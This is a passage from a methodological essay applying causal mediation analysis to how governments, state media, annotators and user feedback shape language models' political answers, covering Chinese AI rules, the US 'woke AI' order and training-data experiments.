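Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, distinguish gaps that arise by chance in a sample from structural gaps, where a combination cannot occur. A regression can sometimes extrapolate across a chance gap, but no statistical procedure can repair a structural one, so the analyst has to change the population or the effect under study. A larger sample of Chinese chatbots would not help, because every one of them would fall in the same cell.

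Cross-world independence, by contrast, may hold automatically here. If an indifferent party would have issued no political content rules, M(0) is 0 for every model, and a constant is independent of everything. Y(1, M(0)) is then Y(1, 0), which involves only one world, so an experiment could in principle estimate it by exempting some Chinese developers from the rules.

Some existing models come close to the missing cell. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM that its developers released before the Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. It refused 10 per cent of questions, while the three later Chinese models averaged 43 per cent. Taken at face value, the difference of 33 percentage points would be the effect of the rules. But Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its low rate. It was also subject to some political control, since Chinese technology companies were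 already responsible for removing prohibited content from their platforms.

Another candidate is a Chinese model with open weights, which anyone can download and run abroad. The rules don't govern a foreign company that hosts the model, but they did apply to the developer if it also offered the model to the public in China. Any training the developer did to satisfy the regulator remains in the weights.

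### Censored text as a treatment-induced confounder

The party's preferences shaped Chinese models' training data long before the Measures existed. Decades of online censorship have removed much of what Chinese users wrote about protests, while official positions remain widely available. The party changes the text a model learns from, L, and L changes Y directly. An experiment with state-media text isolates this direct route.

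L can also affect how a company complies. If a model was trained on little text about the Tiananmen massacre, the company has less to suppress and may need less filtering and retraining to pass the security assessment. If M measures how much filtering the regulator effectively demands, L affects both M and Y and is a treatment-induced confounder.

The consequences depend on how the analyst defines M. If M records only whether political content rules apply, and nobody would face them under an indifferent party, M(0) is 0 whatever text Chinese models learn from. The analyst then needs data only on the text they actually learn from. If some developers were also free of the rules, ordinary adjustment for that text would work, provided nothing else confounded M and Y.

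This shortcut fails if M measures the amount of filtering. An indifferent party might still require filters against fraud or pornography, and the amount of filtering needed would depend on the text. Y(1, M(0)) would then combine the direct effect of a censored internet with the amount of filtering needed for an uncensored one. L would be a recanting witness, like the user base in the GPT-4o case.

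The Measures also require developers to ensure that their training data are lawful, and the CAC says its 2025 campaign led BaiChuan to drop some sources. An article's absence from a training set is part of the direct effect if a censor deleted the article in 2012, but part of the indirect effect if a developer removed it in 2025 to satisfy the regulator. The finished model would be the same in both cases, so an analyst would need the developer's records to tell them apart.

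### Business motives and anticipation

Market incentives could confound the relationship between the rules and the refusals, even among developers with identical training data. A company with a popular consumer chatbot probably attracts more attention from regulators than a university laboratory does. It also has more to lose from a political scandal, so it might avoid political questions without any rule. An analyst who ignores the size of the consumer business will attribute refusals to the rules when commercial caution would have produced them anyway.

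Some of that caution may come from the party. State agencies buy software, and a company that annoys officials may lose contracts. The business motive is then another consequence of A that affects both M and Y, rather than a baseline covariate, even among companies of equal size.

Companies can also act before a rule exists. Suppose a developer's models would refuse 5 per cent of political questions if it expected no rule. Because it expects one, it raises the rate to 25 per cent, then to 35 per cent once the rule takes effect. Comparing releases before and after that date gives an effect of 10 percentage points, although the rule and the expectation of it together added 30.

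This creates a timing problem and also violates consistency, because M = 0 describes both companies that expect no rule and companies preparing for one, and the two behave differently. The analyst could date M from when companies first expected the rule, but different companies may have begun to expect it at different times. In China, companies may have expected such a rule for a long time, because the Measures extend a censorship system they already knew.

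### How much nine models can show

Pan and Xu assess the differences with a regression on 2,175 observations, each a question put to a model. BaiChuan's refusal rate is 60 percentage points above GPT-3.5's, with a standard error of 3.4 points. This is strong evidence that these two models differ on questions of this kind, but it does not show how much another Chinese developer's model would differ from another American one.

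The relevant units for a claim about origin are the models. If origin made no difference and the nine models were independent, the chance that the four Chinese models would have the four highest refusal rates is 1 in 126. But of the other five models, OpenAI developed three, and two are versions of Meta's Llama2. If we count developers instead of models, there are four Chinese and two American developers, and the chance rises to 1 in 15.

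This calculation probably understates the evidence, because it uses only the ranking, not the size of the gap. It still concerns the total difference between Chinese and American models. When the treatment is the party's preferences, there is really only one treated unit, China, however many Chinese models are included.

### Refusals by models from other countries

Models from outside China offer a different kind of check, because the Measures do not bind an American company serving a user in Australia. If that company's models are more reluctant to criticise China's leaders than other leaders, some influence must reach them by a path other than Chinese regulation.

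The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) provides evidence of this kind. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models in March 2026, eight from American companies and two from DeepSeek. It sent English prompts from an Australian address to servers located mainly in the United States. One prompt asked for a protest flyer and another for a satirical limerick, both criticising leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US do not.

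The models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14 per cent of requests about the permissive ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 per cent and 0 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59 per cent and 16 per cent, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none. Llama and Claude both refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping and none of the five for a flyer criticising Donald Trump.

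The figures for some other models are unreliable. For permissive jurisdictions, the Board's text gives DeepSeek's models the rates that one of its tables gives Google's Gemini models, and vice versa, so someone probably swapped the labels. Whichever version is correct, the eight American models alone show a gap of roughly 20 points.

Domestic regulation therefore cannot be the only path by which restrictive governments get gentler treatment from AI models. The Oversight Board could not determine the cause. The models may have absorbed patterns from their training text, or developers may have trained them to avoid putting dissidents at risk. In the second case, the government still influences the models, since criticism is dangerous only where the authorities punish it, but it can do so without any rule for AI developers.

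Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests for material critical of Taiwan's leaders and institutions, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other four permissive jurisdictions. Local law does not easily explain the difference, because Taiwan does not punish such criticism. Beijing's claim to the island may have made the subject look contentious in the training text, or developers may have taught their models to be careful with territorial disputes.

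These results do not undermine the gap that Pan and Xu found, because the tasks differ. Pan and Xu asked for information, which the American models almost never refused to give, while the Board asked for political attacks. The additional influence could matter a good deal for protest flyers and hardly at all for factual questions, so the share of the effect that runs through regulation may differ between the two outcomes.

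The Board's tests also provide newer evidence on two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, both of which almost always gave a political opinion when asked for one. The tests asked whether China's leaders and institutions were doing a good job, deserved support or should face protests. All 60 of V3.2's answers supported the leaders and institutions, as did 84 per cent of R1's 56 answers, compared with 2 per cent of Grok 4 Fast's 60. Only 2 per cent of R1's answers about Turkey's authorities supported them, so R1 does not favour every restrictive government.

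Counting only refusals would have missed this difference. The Board ran the DeepSeek models on a Google cloud service and switched off the service's additional content filters, so the preference for China's authorities probably comes from the models' training rather than from a filter on a Chinese website. The preference could still have come from the training text or from training meant to satisfy the regulator.

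### The US order on "woke AI"

Democratic governments also try to influence how models answer political questions. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs unless a user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

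Positivity is less of a problem here. Under the order (Federal Register, 2025), the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private marketplace, and conditions apply only to federal purchases. Developers that do not sell to the government are therefore free of the rule but live under the same administration, so they could fill the cell that is empty in China. But companies choose whether to seek federal contracts, and those that do may already differ in politics, customers or products. The comparison would need data on whatever drives that choice.

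Anticipation is a serious problem because the rule arrived in stages. The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to issue guidance and agencies another 90 days to adopt procedures, according to Akin's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). OMB issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, made its AI contract clause mandatory only from 19 October 2026.

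A developer thus had almost 15 months between the order and that clause to adjust its models. An analyst who dates the rule from October 2026 would count any adjustment made in that period as behaviour unaffected by the rule. Dating it from July 2025 would avoid this error but treat companies as subject to requirements that nobody had yet written.

Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reports that the final clause dropped most of the earlier drafts' references to "unbiased AI principles" and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The clause keeps the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase critics consider unclear. A company that prepared for the stricter drafts may have changed its model more than the final clause required.

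The order remains in force. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued its own guidance, which describes compliance as mandatory. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that contractors must respond within 15 business days to written notice of an apparent violation. Depending on the risk, officials may also ask about a model's training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards.

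If a company revises all of these in one release, the analyst can observe only their combined effect on the model's answers. Even if the analyst could attribute that effect to the order, it would be unclear which requirement had caused it. The order itself combines two aims, and a model that admits uncertainty more often might look less partisan even if its developer had done nothing about ideology.

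Published figures on political slant do not show whether the order has had any effect. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), reports on a Washington Post analysis of chatbot answers on about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning answers 43 per cent of the time, presented both sides 47 per cent of the time, and never gave only a right-leaning view.

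These figures cover only one period, so the order may have had no effect, or it may have moved the models from a position even further to the left. To estimate the effect, researchers would have to ask the same questions of models released before July 2025 and of later ones, from companies with and without federal contracts. The companies without contracts would be a fair comparison only if they had not changed their own models in the hope of winning a contract.

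## Interventional and separable effects as substitutes

The natural indirect effect depends on how one unit's values under two treatment levels are related, and no data set records both. Statisticians have proposed two kinds of substitute, though neither measures quite the same thing. Interventional effects are defined by replacing each unit's own mediator value with a random draw, and separable effects by splitting the treatment into parts that someone could change one at a time.

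### Drawing the mediator at random

Let G(a) be a random draw from the distribution of M(a) among units with the same covariates C. For a question put to a language model, M(0) is the question's own label under indifference, while G(0) is the label that some comparable question, picked by lottery, would get. The interventional indirect effect (IIE) and interventional direct effect (IDE) are:

IIE = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

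IDE = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

The lottery ignores everything about the question except C, so G(0) is independent of Y(1, m) by construction. The NIE needs cross-world independence to get the same result for M(0). If the analyst has data on a treatment-induced confounder L, such as the user base in the GPT-4o case, the calculation runs as follows:

1. E[Y(a, G(a')) | C] = Σₘ E[Y(a, m) | C] × P(M(a') = m | C), because the draw is independent of the potential outcomes.

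2. E[Y(a, m) | C] = Σₗ E[Y | A = a, L = l, M = m, C] × P(L = l | A = a, C), which is ordinary adjustment for L at one treatment level.

3. P(M(a') = m | C) = P(M = m | A = a', C), because nothing confounds the treatment and the mediator.

Together these give the identifying formula:

E[Y(a, G(a')) | C] = Σₗ Σₘ E[Y | A = a, L = l, M = m, C] × P(L = l | A = a, C) × P(M = m | A = a', C)

The last step is to average over C. The formula never pairs L(a) with L(a'), the combination that made the user base a recanting witness. In the earlier feedback model with an interaction between L and M, the NIE could be anywhere between 0.99 and 1.39, depending on a correlation that cannot be estimated from any data, while the IIE is 0.99 regardless of that correlation.

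### What the analyst must still assume

The treatment must still be unconfounded given C, and consistency must hold. The assumption about the mediator becomes:

M ⟂ Y(a, m) | A = a, L, C

The analyst can now adjust for confounders that the treatment affects, but must have measured all of them. In the earlier example of an unrecorded developer's norm, the formula would still give about 0.135 even though both the NIE and the IIE are 0.04.

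Positivity becomes more demanding, because every mediator value that occurs under a' must also occur under a, at every level of L that occurs under a. Chatton and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of 6,224 students, in which the treatment was childhood exposure to violence, the mediator was religious involvement and the outcome was dating violence. For one of the two natural decompositions, they found no positivity violations when they ignored post-traumatic stress, but found one when they included it as L. Among 51 unexposed students with similar stress scores and similarly educated mothers, none reported the second-highest level of religious involvement, although 5 per cent of all unexposed students with similarly educated mothers did.

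Interventional effects do not solve the positivity problem with the Chinese rules either, because the analyst still needs Chinese models that are not subject to the rules, and none are in public service.

### Why the parts may not add up to the total

A release given a random draw gets the feedback of some other release, which may have had a different user base. Y(1, G(1)) can therefore differ from Y(1), even on average, so the IIE and IDE need not sum to the total effect. Zhou and Wodtke call the sum of the IIE and IDE the *overall effect*.

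In the feedback model with the interaction, the overall effect and the total effect both happen to be 1.49, because the group's preference leaves the covariance between L and M at 0.4. Suppose the preference also made ratings more sensitive to the user base, raising that covariance to 0.8 without changing any averages. The total effect would rise to 1.69, but the overall effect would stay at 1.49 because the lottery breaks the link between each release's user base and its own feedback.

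The difference between the two indirect effects is easy to see when the mediator takes two values and there are no covariates. As before, D is the effect of the labels on a question's answer when the group wants caution.

NIE = E[(M(1) − M(0)) × D]

IIE = E[M(1) − M(0)] × E[D]

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the average, across questions, of the shift in each question's labels times the effect of labels on that question, while the interventional indirect effect (IIE) is the average shift times the average effect. The two are equal when the shift and the effect are uncorrelated across questions, which follows if all the assumptions behind the mediation formula hold.

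The effects can also be equal when L is present. Chatton and colleagues note that this happens when L and M do not interact, and in the linear feedback model without an interaction both effects are 0.54. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, proves that they are equal if the treatment and the mediator do not interact on average among units with the same C and the same M(0). Under that condition the data also identify the NIE, so the analyst does not need a substitute.

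In the contested-question example, the mediation formula gave 0.16 although the NIE was zero. That value is correct for the IIE, because assigning labels at random from their distribution in an indifferent world would lower the rate of cautious answers by 16 percentage points.

### An indirect effect that no question has

Miles argues that a measure of mediation should be zero whenever the treatment changes no unit's outcome through the mediator. He calls this the *sharp null criterion*. The NIE meets it because it averages the units' indirect effects, which are all zero in that situation. The IIE can still be nonzero, as a case with two types of question shows.

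| | Policy questions (half) | Expert-labelled questions (half) |
|---|---|---|
| Label if the group is indifferent, M(0) | 0 | 0 |
| Label if the group wants caution, M(1) | 1 | 0 |
| Answer when the label is m | 0, whatever m is | m |

The group changes the labels on policy questions, but a fixed policy determines the model's answers to them. On expert-labelled questions, the labels would determine the answer, but experts keep them at 0 whatever the group wants. The model therefore does not answer any question cautiously under either treatment level. The total effect is 0, and no question has an indirect effect.

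The lottery gives a different result. When the group wants caution, half of all labels are 1, so G(1) is 1 for half of the expert-labelled questions. The model answers those questions, a quarter of the total, cautiously. G(0) is always 0, so the IIE is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. The formula above gives the same value because the labels shift by 0.5 on average and have an average effect of 0.5.

This 0.25 is the true value of the IIE, not sampling error. It would not appear in the developer's ordinary records, because expert-labelled questions never receive cautious labels, but the developer would find it by running an experiment that assigned labels at random. Miles's own counterexample satisfies positivity, and its IIE can come arbitrarily close to 0.25 or −0.25.

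If the analyst knows each question's type and adds it to C, mediator values are drawn at random within each type. Policy questions then receive only 1s, which do not affect their answers, and expert-labelled questions receive only 0s, so the IIE is zero for both types. This works only if the type is set before the treatment. If the group's campaign decides which questions come under the fixed policy, the type is a treatment-induced confounder and does not belong in C. Miles considered two ways of drawing the mediator within levels of such a confounder and found that neither solves the problem in general.

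VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated this kind of case in 2017 but expected it only in "extremely unusual settings", because it arises only when the units whose mediator responds to the treatment are entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles replies that ruling the case out requires another assumption, and that the effect can have the wrong sign even when the two sets of units are guaranteed to overlap.

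For example, suppose the group makes the labels cautious on half of the questions. Cautious labels make the answer cautious on a fifth of these and have no effect on the rest. On the other half of the questions, experts set the labels regardless of the group, and cautious labels would turn a cautious answer into a frank one. The NIE is 0.10. The average effect of the labels is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the IIE is 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.20, although the group's influence through the labels makes no answer less cautious.

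Complete separation may well be rare, but partial separation is plausible in AI development. Developers have most reason to write a fixed policy for the subjects on which groups campaign, and labels affect the answers least where there is a fixed policy. If the group shifts labels by 0.6 on half of the questions and by 0.2 on the other half, while labels change the answers by 0.2 on the first half and by 0.6 on the second, the NIE is 0.12 and the IIE is 0.16. An analyst who reported the IIE as the group's influence through the labels would then overstate that influence by a third.

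### Policies that change the mediator's distribution

Defenders of interventional effects reply that many researchers want to know what would happen if someone changed the distribution of the mediator, whether or not this reveals a mechanism. Miles accepts this use. In research on health disparities, an interventional effect can describe how much the health of a disadvantaged population would improve if a mediator such as access to care were distributed as it is in an advantaged one. VanderWeele and Robinson defined a version that requires no intervention on group membership, which suits treatments such as race or nationality that nobody can assign.

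Whether changing the annotator pool is a policy of this kind depends on the choice of mediator. If M is the label on each question, new annotators would choose labels by reading the questions, not at random. In the two-type example, replacing the annotators on the policy questions would change no answers, even though the IIE is 0.25. The IIE describes such a replacement only if C includes the features that make labels respond to the group and answers respond to labels.

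If M is instead the share of group members among the people who label a question, a developer can set that share and assign annotators at random. The IIE then measures the result of a policy the developer could carry out. The same holds for user feedback if the developer reweights ratings so that the overall signal follows the distribution expected from an indifferent group, regardless of which users each release attracted.

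A positive IIE does not, however, settle questions of responsibility. Someone who asks whether a group made a model refuse through its influence on the annotators wants to know what happened to those particular answers. Miles makes the same point about HIV patients in Nigeria. An earlier analysis estimated an effect of the drug regimen through adherence of 0.14 percentage points in the risk that treatment fails to control the virus. The estimate was not statistically significant, and even if it were correct, as an interventional effect it would not show that adherence transmitted the regimen's effect in any patient.

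### When nobody has recorded the confounder

The identifying formula requires data on L, but analysts outside a company rarely have a record of its user base. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (Zhang, Shan and Li, 2026) shows how two imperfect indicators of L, called *proxies*, can replace those data. The method estimates interventional effects, which are defined without reference to L and so remain well defined even when nobody can measure it.

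The proxies Z and W must satisfy two conditions:

Z ⟂ Y | A, L, M, C

W ⟂ (M, Z) | A, L, C

Z may affect the mediator but can be related to the outcome only through L and the other variables in the condition. W may affect the outcome but must be unrelated to the mediator and to Z once L and the other variables are known. For user feedback, Z could be the share of conversations held late at night, if people rate answers more generously then. W could be an independent survey of what people use the chatbot for, which the developer's staff read before setting its default personality.

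The analyst then looks for a *bridge function* h of W that predicts the outcome equally well at every value of Z:

E[Y | Z, A = a, M, C] = E[h(W, M, C) | Z, A = a, M, C]

In a constructed example, the group prefers agreeable answers and the feedback signal has one given value. Unknown to the analyst, 60 per cent of releases used mainly for personal advice turn out agreeable, compared with 20 per cent of the others, and the survey identifies the main use correctly 80 per cent of the time. The analyst sees only this:

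| | Much late-night use (Z = 1) | Little late-night use (Z = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable releases | 48% | 32% |
| Survey indicates personal advice (W = 1) | 62% | 38% |

Writing h₁ and h₀ for the values of the bridge function at W = 1 and W = 0, the table gives two equations:

0.62h₁ + 0.38h₀ = 0.48

0.38h₁ + 0.62h₀ = 0.32

The solution is h₁ = 0.73 and h₀ = 0.07. Suppose the survey indicates personal advice for 56 per cent of all releases under the group's preference. The average outcome with the feedback signal set to this value is then 0.56 × 0.73 + 0.44 × 0.07 = 0.44. This is correct, because 60 per cent of those releases really are used mainly for personal advice, and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44. Repeating the calculation for each value of the signal and weighting by its distribution under a' gives E[Y(a, G(a'))].

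The proxies must also carry enough information about L, a requirement called *completeness*. If late-night use were unrelated to the user base, the two equations would be identical and have no unique solution. For categorical variables, Zhang and colleagues explain that each proxy needs at least as many categories as L. User bases differ by age, purpose, language and much else, so a single survey question would not be enough.

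The independence conditions are also hard to defend. If the survey reaches mostly people who also rate answers, W may be related to M even among releases with the same user base. Zhang and colleagues combine four versions of their formula into an estimator that works if the statistical models behind at least one version are correct, but this does not protect against bad proxies. The method also needs many comparable releases, which no developer has.

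### Splitting the treatment

Separable effects come from splitting the treatment into components and intervening on those instead of on the mediator. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, illustrate this with a trial of a programme to stop smoking, where the mediator is high blood pressure and the outcome is a heart attack. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in cigarettes do not affect blood pressure. The direct effect of smoking is then the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes compared with no cigarettes. This definition requires neither a potential outcome under two conflicting treatments nor an intervention on blood pressure.

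Let A_M be the component of the treatment that acts on the mediator and A_Y the component that acts on the outcome by other routes. In the existing data, both always equal A, since people smoke ordinary cigarettes or none. To use these data, the analyst needs two *dismissible component conditions*, which describe a trial that sets the components separately:

P(M = m | A_M, A_Y = 1, C) = P(M = m | A_M, A_Y = 0, C)

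E[Y | A_M = 1, A_Y, M = m, C] = E[Y | A_M = 0, A_Y, M = m, C]

Under the first condition, we can estimate the blood pressure of people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes from non-smokers. Under the second, we can estimate their rate of heart attacks at each level of blood pressure from ordinary smokers. The average outcome with A_M = 0 and A_Y = 1 is then Σₘ E[Y | A = 1, M = m, C] × P(M = m | A = 0, C), averaged over C, which is the mediation formula again. Lai and colleagues extend the conditions to several mediators.

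The analyst obtains the same number from the same data, but an experiment can now show that number to be wrong. Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, researchers can assign them at random and compare the rate of heart attacks with the formula's prediction. Robins and colleagues contrast this with a trial that randomises A and M, which also has four arms but can never produce Y(1, M(0)).

For annotators, A_M could be the group's presence in the annotator pool and A_Y its lobbying of the team that writes the rules for the model's answers. A developer could assign topics at random to the four combinations. With the rates from the original numerical example, the conditions predict these results:

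| Group in the annotator pool (A_M) | Group lobbies the policy team (A_Y) | Cautious labels | Cautious answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 | 0.68 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| Yes | No | 0.7 | 0.27 |
| No | No | 0.3 | 0.23 |

If lobbying alone raised the share of cautious labels above 0.3, the first condition would be false. To test the second, the developer would compare answers to questions with the same label, with and without the group in the pool. If either condition failed, the trial would still show each component's effect, but the effect of A_M would no longer be the effect through the labels.

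The split does not remove hidden confounding. Robins and colleagues describe two hypothetical studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. In one, people choose whether to take it. In the other, researchers assign it at random and open a clinic to treat a side effect that damages the eyes. People inclined to accept medical care take the drug more often in the first study and get more treatment at the clinic in the second. This inclination is a cross-world confounder, like the gene in the knee surgery example. Randomising both the study and the drug would not reveal it. Opening the clinic to people who choose the drug themselves would reveal it, because their inclination would then affect both whether they take the drug and how well they see.

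The contested-question example has the same structure, with the instructions to annotators as A_M and the policy review as A_Y. With a review but no instructions, the rate of cautious answers would be 0.68 instead of the predicted 0.52. This is the same rate as with the unrelated reviews described earlier. The trial would therefore reveal an error that no experiment on A and M could detect.

### Where the split breaks down

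Of the three channels, annotation comes closest to being fully separable, because a group can join the annotator pool without lobbying anyone and can lobby without joining the pool. Lobbying can still change the labels if the policy team also writes the annotators' guide. Objections that annotators raise in a chat room like InstructGPT's could also change a company's rules without passing through any label. A developer could reduce both effects by keeping the guide fixed and the policy and annotation teams apart during the trial. Because of interference between topics, a reliable test might also need separate training runs for each arm.

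With user feedback, the natural split is between how the group's members rate answers (A_M) and how they use the product (A_Y). The user base L depends on A_Y and affects the ratings, which violates the first condition as written. The analyst can instead require the condition to hold only among releases with the same L. The effect of A_M is then the narrower effect along the path A → M → Y, which is 0.30 in the linear model without an interaction.

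This repair works for one update at most. The members' ratings change the next model, which changes who uses it, so L comes to depend on both components. Robins and colleagues show that the separable and natural approaches agree closely unless there is a recanting witness, and the user base becomes one again over several updates. It is also hard to imagine a trial that changes how people rate answers without changing how much they enjoy the product.

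For regulation, we can at least describe the split: a governing party could drop its rules for AI developers (A_M = 0) but keep censoring the internet (A_Y = 1). If M is the amount of filtering a developer must do, the first condition fails, because censored training text leaves less to filter. If M is the rule itself, the condition is easier to accept, but the formula again requires refusal rates for Chinese models not subject to the rules.

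Exempting randomly chosen developers could supply those rates, but only if the developers believed the exemption would last. Otherwise they might keep their filters in case the rules applied to them again.

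## Experiments that set the mediator: state-media text in training data

Researchers cannot exempt Chinese developers from their government's rules, but they can change the text an open model learns from. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with Chinese state media in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a *Nature* paper that reports six studies.

The treatment A is 1 if the Chinese state controls the media and 0 if it does not, the mediator M is the text in a model's training data, and the outcome Y is how favourably the model answers questions about China's leaders and institutions. That text was a treatment-induced confounder when the mediator was regulation. The researchers set M themselves in one of the six studies and observed the text or the answers in the others.

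### From text to behaviour

The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They trained one version on state-scripted news, which the authorities write for newspapers to print, another on other articles in state-controlled media, and a third on Chinese-language pages from CulturaX, a public collection of web text. The baseline was a Llama 2 model trained to follow instructions but not trained on any of this additional text.

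GPT-4o then judged whether each version's answers were more favourable to China than the baseline's. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would judge them more favourable about half the time. After only 6,400 scripted articles, it did so nearly 80 per cent of the time for questions in Chinese about China. In one example from Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the model answered that China is an autocratic country before the extra training and a democratic one afterwards.

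Not all of this effect comes from state control. According to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a page on the study's companion website, all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, with scripted news having the largest effect, other state media a smaller one and general web text the smallest. The gap between the scripted-news version and the CulturaX version is therefore a better measure of the effect of scripted news. It still slightly understates that effect, because CulturaX itself contains state media. At the rate the researchers found there, a random sample of 6,400 documents would include about 105 from state media.

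Scripted news probably also covers politics far more often than ordinary web pages, so some of the gap could come from the subject rather than the state's control of the wording. The other state media provide a partial check, since they also include political news and had a smaller effect. Training a version on independent political news in Chinese, for example from Taiwan, would be a better check.

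The 80 per cent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. A model that became slightly more favourable on four questions in five would get the same score as one that switched from criticism to praise on those questions. The researchers also advise caution because recently added documents tend to influence a model more. Commercial developers mix state media with vast amounts of other text, whereas this experiment added it last, with no other text mixed in.

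Still, the versions started from the same parameters and differed only in the extra text, so the text caused the change. The change also spread to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. It appeared in English too, though more weakly than in Chinese, so comparisons that use a model's English answers as a baseline, including the one by Pan and Xu, may understate the influence of Chinese text.

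### From state control to text

The evidence for the other link is only observational. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* compared CulturaX's 189.5 million Chinese-language documents with scripted news and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. A document counted as a match if its five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with an article's, where 0 means no shared sequences and 1 means the same sequences in the same proportions. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, which is 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention the Party's plenums, the meetings of its Central Committee, 24 per cent matched.

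A match shows that a page shares wording with an official text, but it doesn't show who published the page. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton SPIA (2026) that official phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like part of the wider information environment. Counting reposts makes sense if the aim is to measure the state's influence, but a critical essay that quotes an official text at length could also match.

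Companies do not disclose their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models indirectly. *Memorization Evidence* reports that they gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first halves of 1,000 distinctive phrases from state media and 1,000 from general web text. The models completed 3 to 10 per cent of the state-media phrases, at least as high a rate as for the web phrases. A completion could differ from the original in up to about 40 per cent of its characters, which is a fairly loose standard. The result suggests that the models were trained on state-media text or copies of it. It does not show how much, because official slogans recur in the same words and models memorise text that is repeated often.

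Neither test measures what state control did to the text. The 1.64 per cent figure describes M(1), the Chinese web as it is, while M(0) would be the Chinese web with a free press. Many of the matching documents would not exist in M(0), but other reports on the same events would, and some of those would also be favourable. Censorship also removes criticism, which a count of matching documents cannot capture.

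The researchers therefore chose 37 countries to compare, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its main language. According to *Cross-National Audit*, they put about 135 political questions per country to each of two OpenAI and two Anthropic models, in English and in the local language. GPT-4o judged which of the OpenAI models' two answers was more favourable, and Claude 3 Opus did the same for the Anthropic models, so each judge also rated its own answers. The less free a country's press was, the more often the local-language answer was judged more favourable. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of the study, reports that this happened 75 per cent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet in countries with the worst press-freedom rating and 54 per cent in those with the best. The pattern persisted when the researchers repeated the audit with newer models, including GPT-5.5.

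Using English answers as the baseline removes anything that affects both languages equally, such as a government's actual record, but not differences between the languages themselves. State media can make up a large share of a language's web text because the state publishes a lot or because hardly anyone else does. In Uyghur the share is as high as 17.8 per cent, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state-media articles. Developers may also test their models less thoroughly in smaller languages. Waight and colleagues call the cross-country result correlational and rely on the studies of China for the mechanism.

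### Why the two links do not multiply

Multiplying the average effect of state control on the text by the average effect of the text on the answers gives a product of averages, as with interventional effects, whereas the NIE is an average of products. Steen and Vansteelandt explain that the two differ when units with a large first effect tend to have an especially large or small second one.

In a constructed example, half of the questions concern national leaders and half concern local courts. State control adds a lot of official text about leaders, but the training data already contains so much about them that each addition has little effect on the model.

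| | Leaders | Courts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the share of state text, in percentage points | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| Increase in favourable answers for each point of state text | 0.2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Increase in favourable answers through the text | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The NIE is 4 percentage points, but multiplying the averages gives 11 × 1.1 = 12.1. If the two effects in the second row changed places, the NIE would be (40 + 0.4)/2 = 20.2, and the product of the averages would still be 12.1. Multiplying within each topic before averaging would fix this error, but the same problem could remain among questions on one topic.

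The multiplication is not possible for the state-media study because the first factor requires M(0), which nobody has observed. The two links also use different scales. One is a share of a huge web collection, the other is a count of documents, in the tens of thousands, added at the end of training, and there is no established way to convert between them.

### Parallel and encouragement designs

*Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) examines how much more researchers can learn by manipulating the mediator. It proposes designs that are more informative than the usual experiment, which randomises only the treatment. If the mediator and outcome each take two values, the range of NIEs compatible with the usual experiment always includes zero, so that experiment alone cannot show even whether the effect is positive or negative.

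| Design | What researchers randomise | What the data identify | What researchers must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | A in one group of units, both A and M in another | The total effect and controlled direct effects, and the NIE if there is no interaction | A set mediator acts like a natural one; for the NIE, no interaction within any unit |
| Parallel encouragement | A, and encouragement towards a high or low M | A range for the NIE among units that respond to the encouragement | Encouragement affects Y only through M and never has the opposite effect on M |
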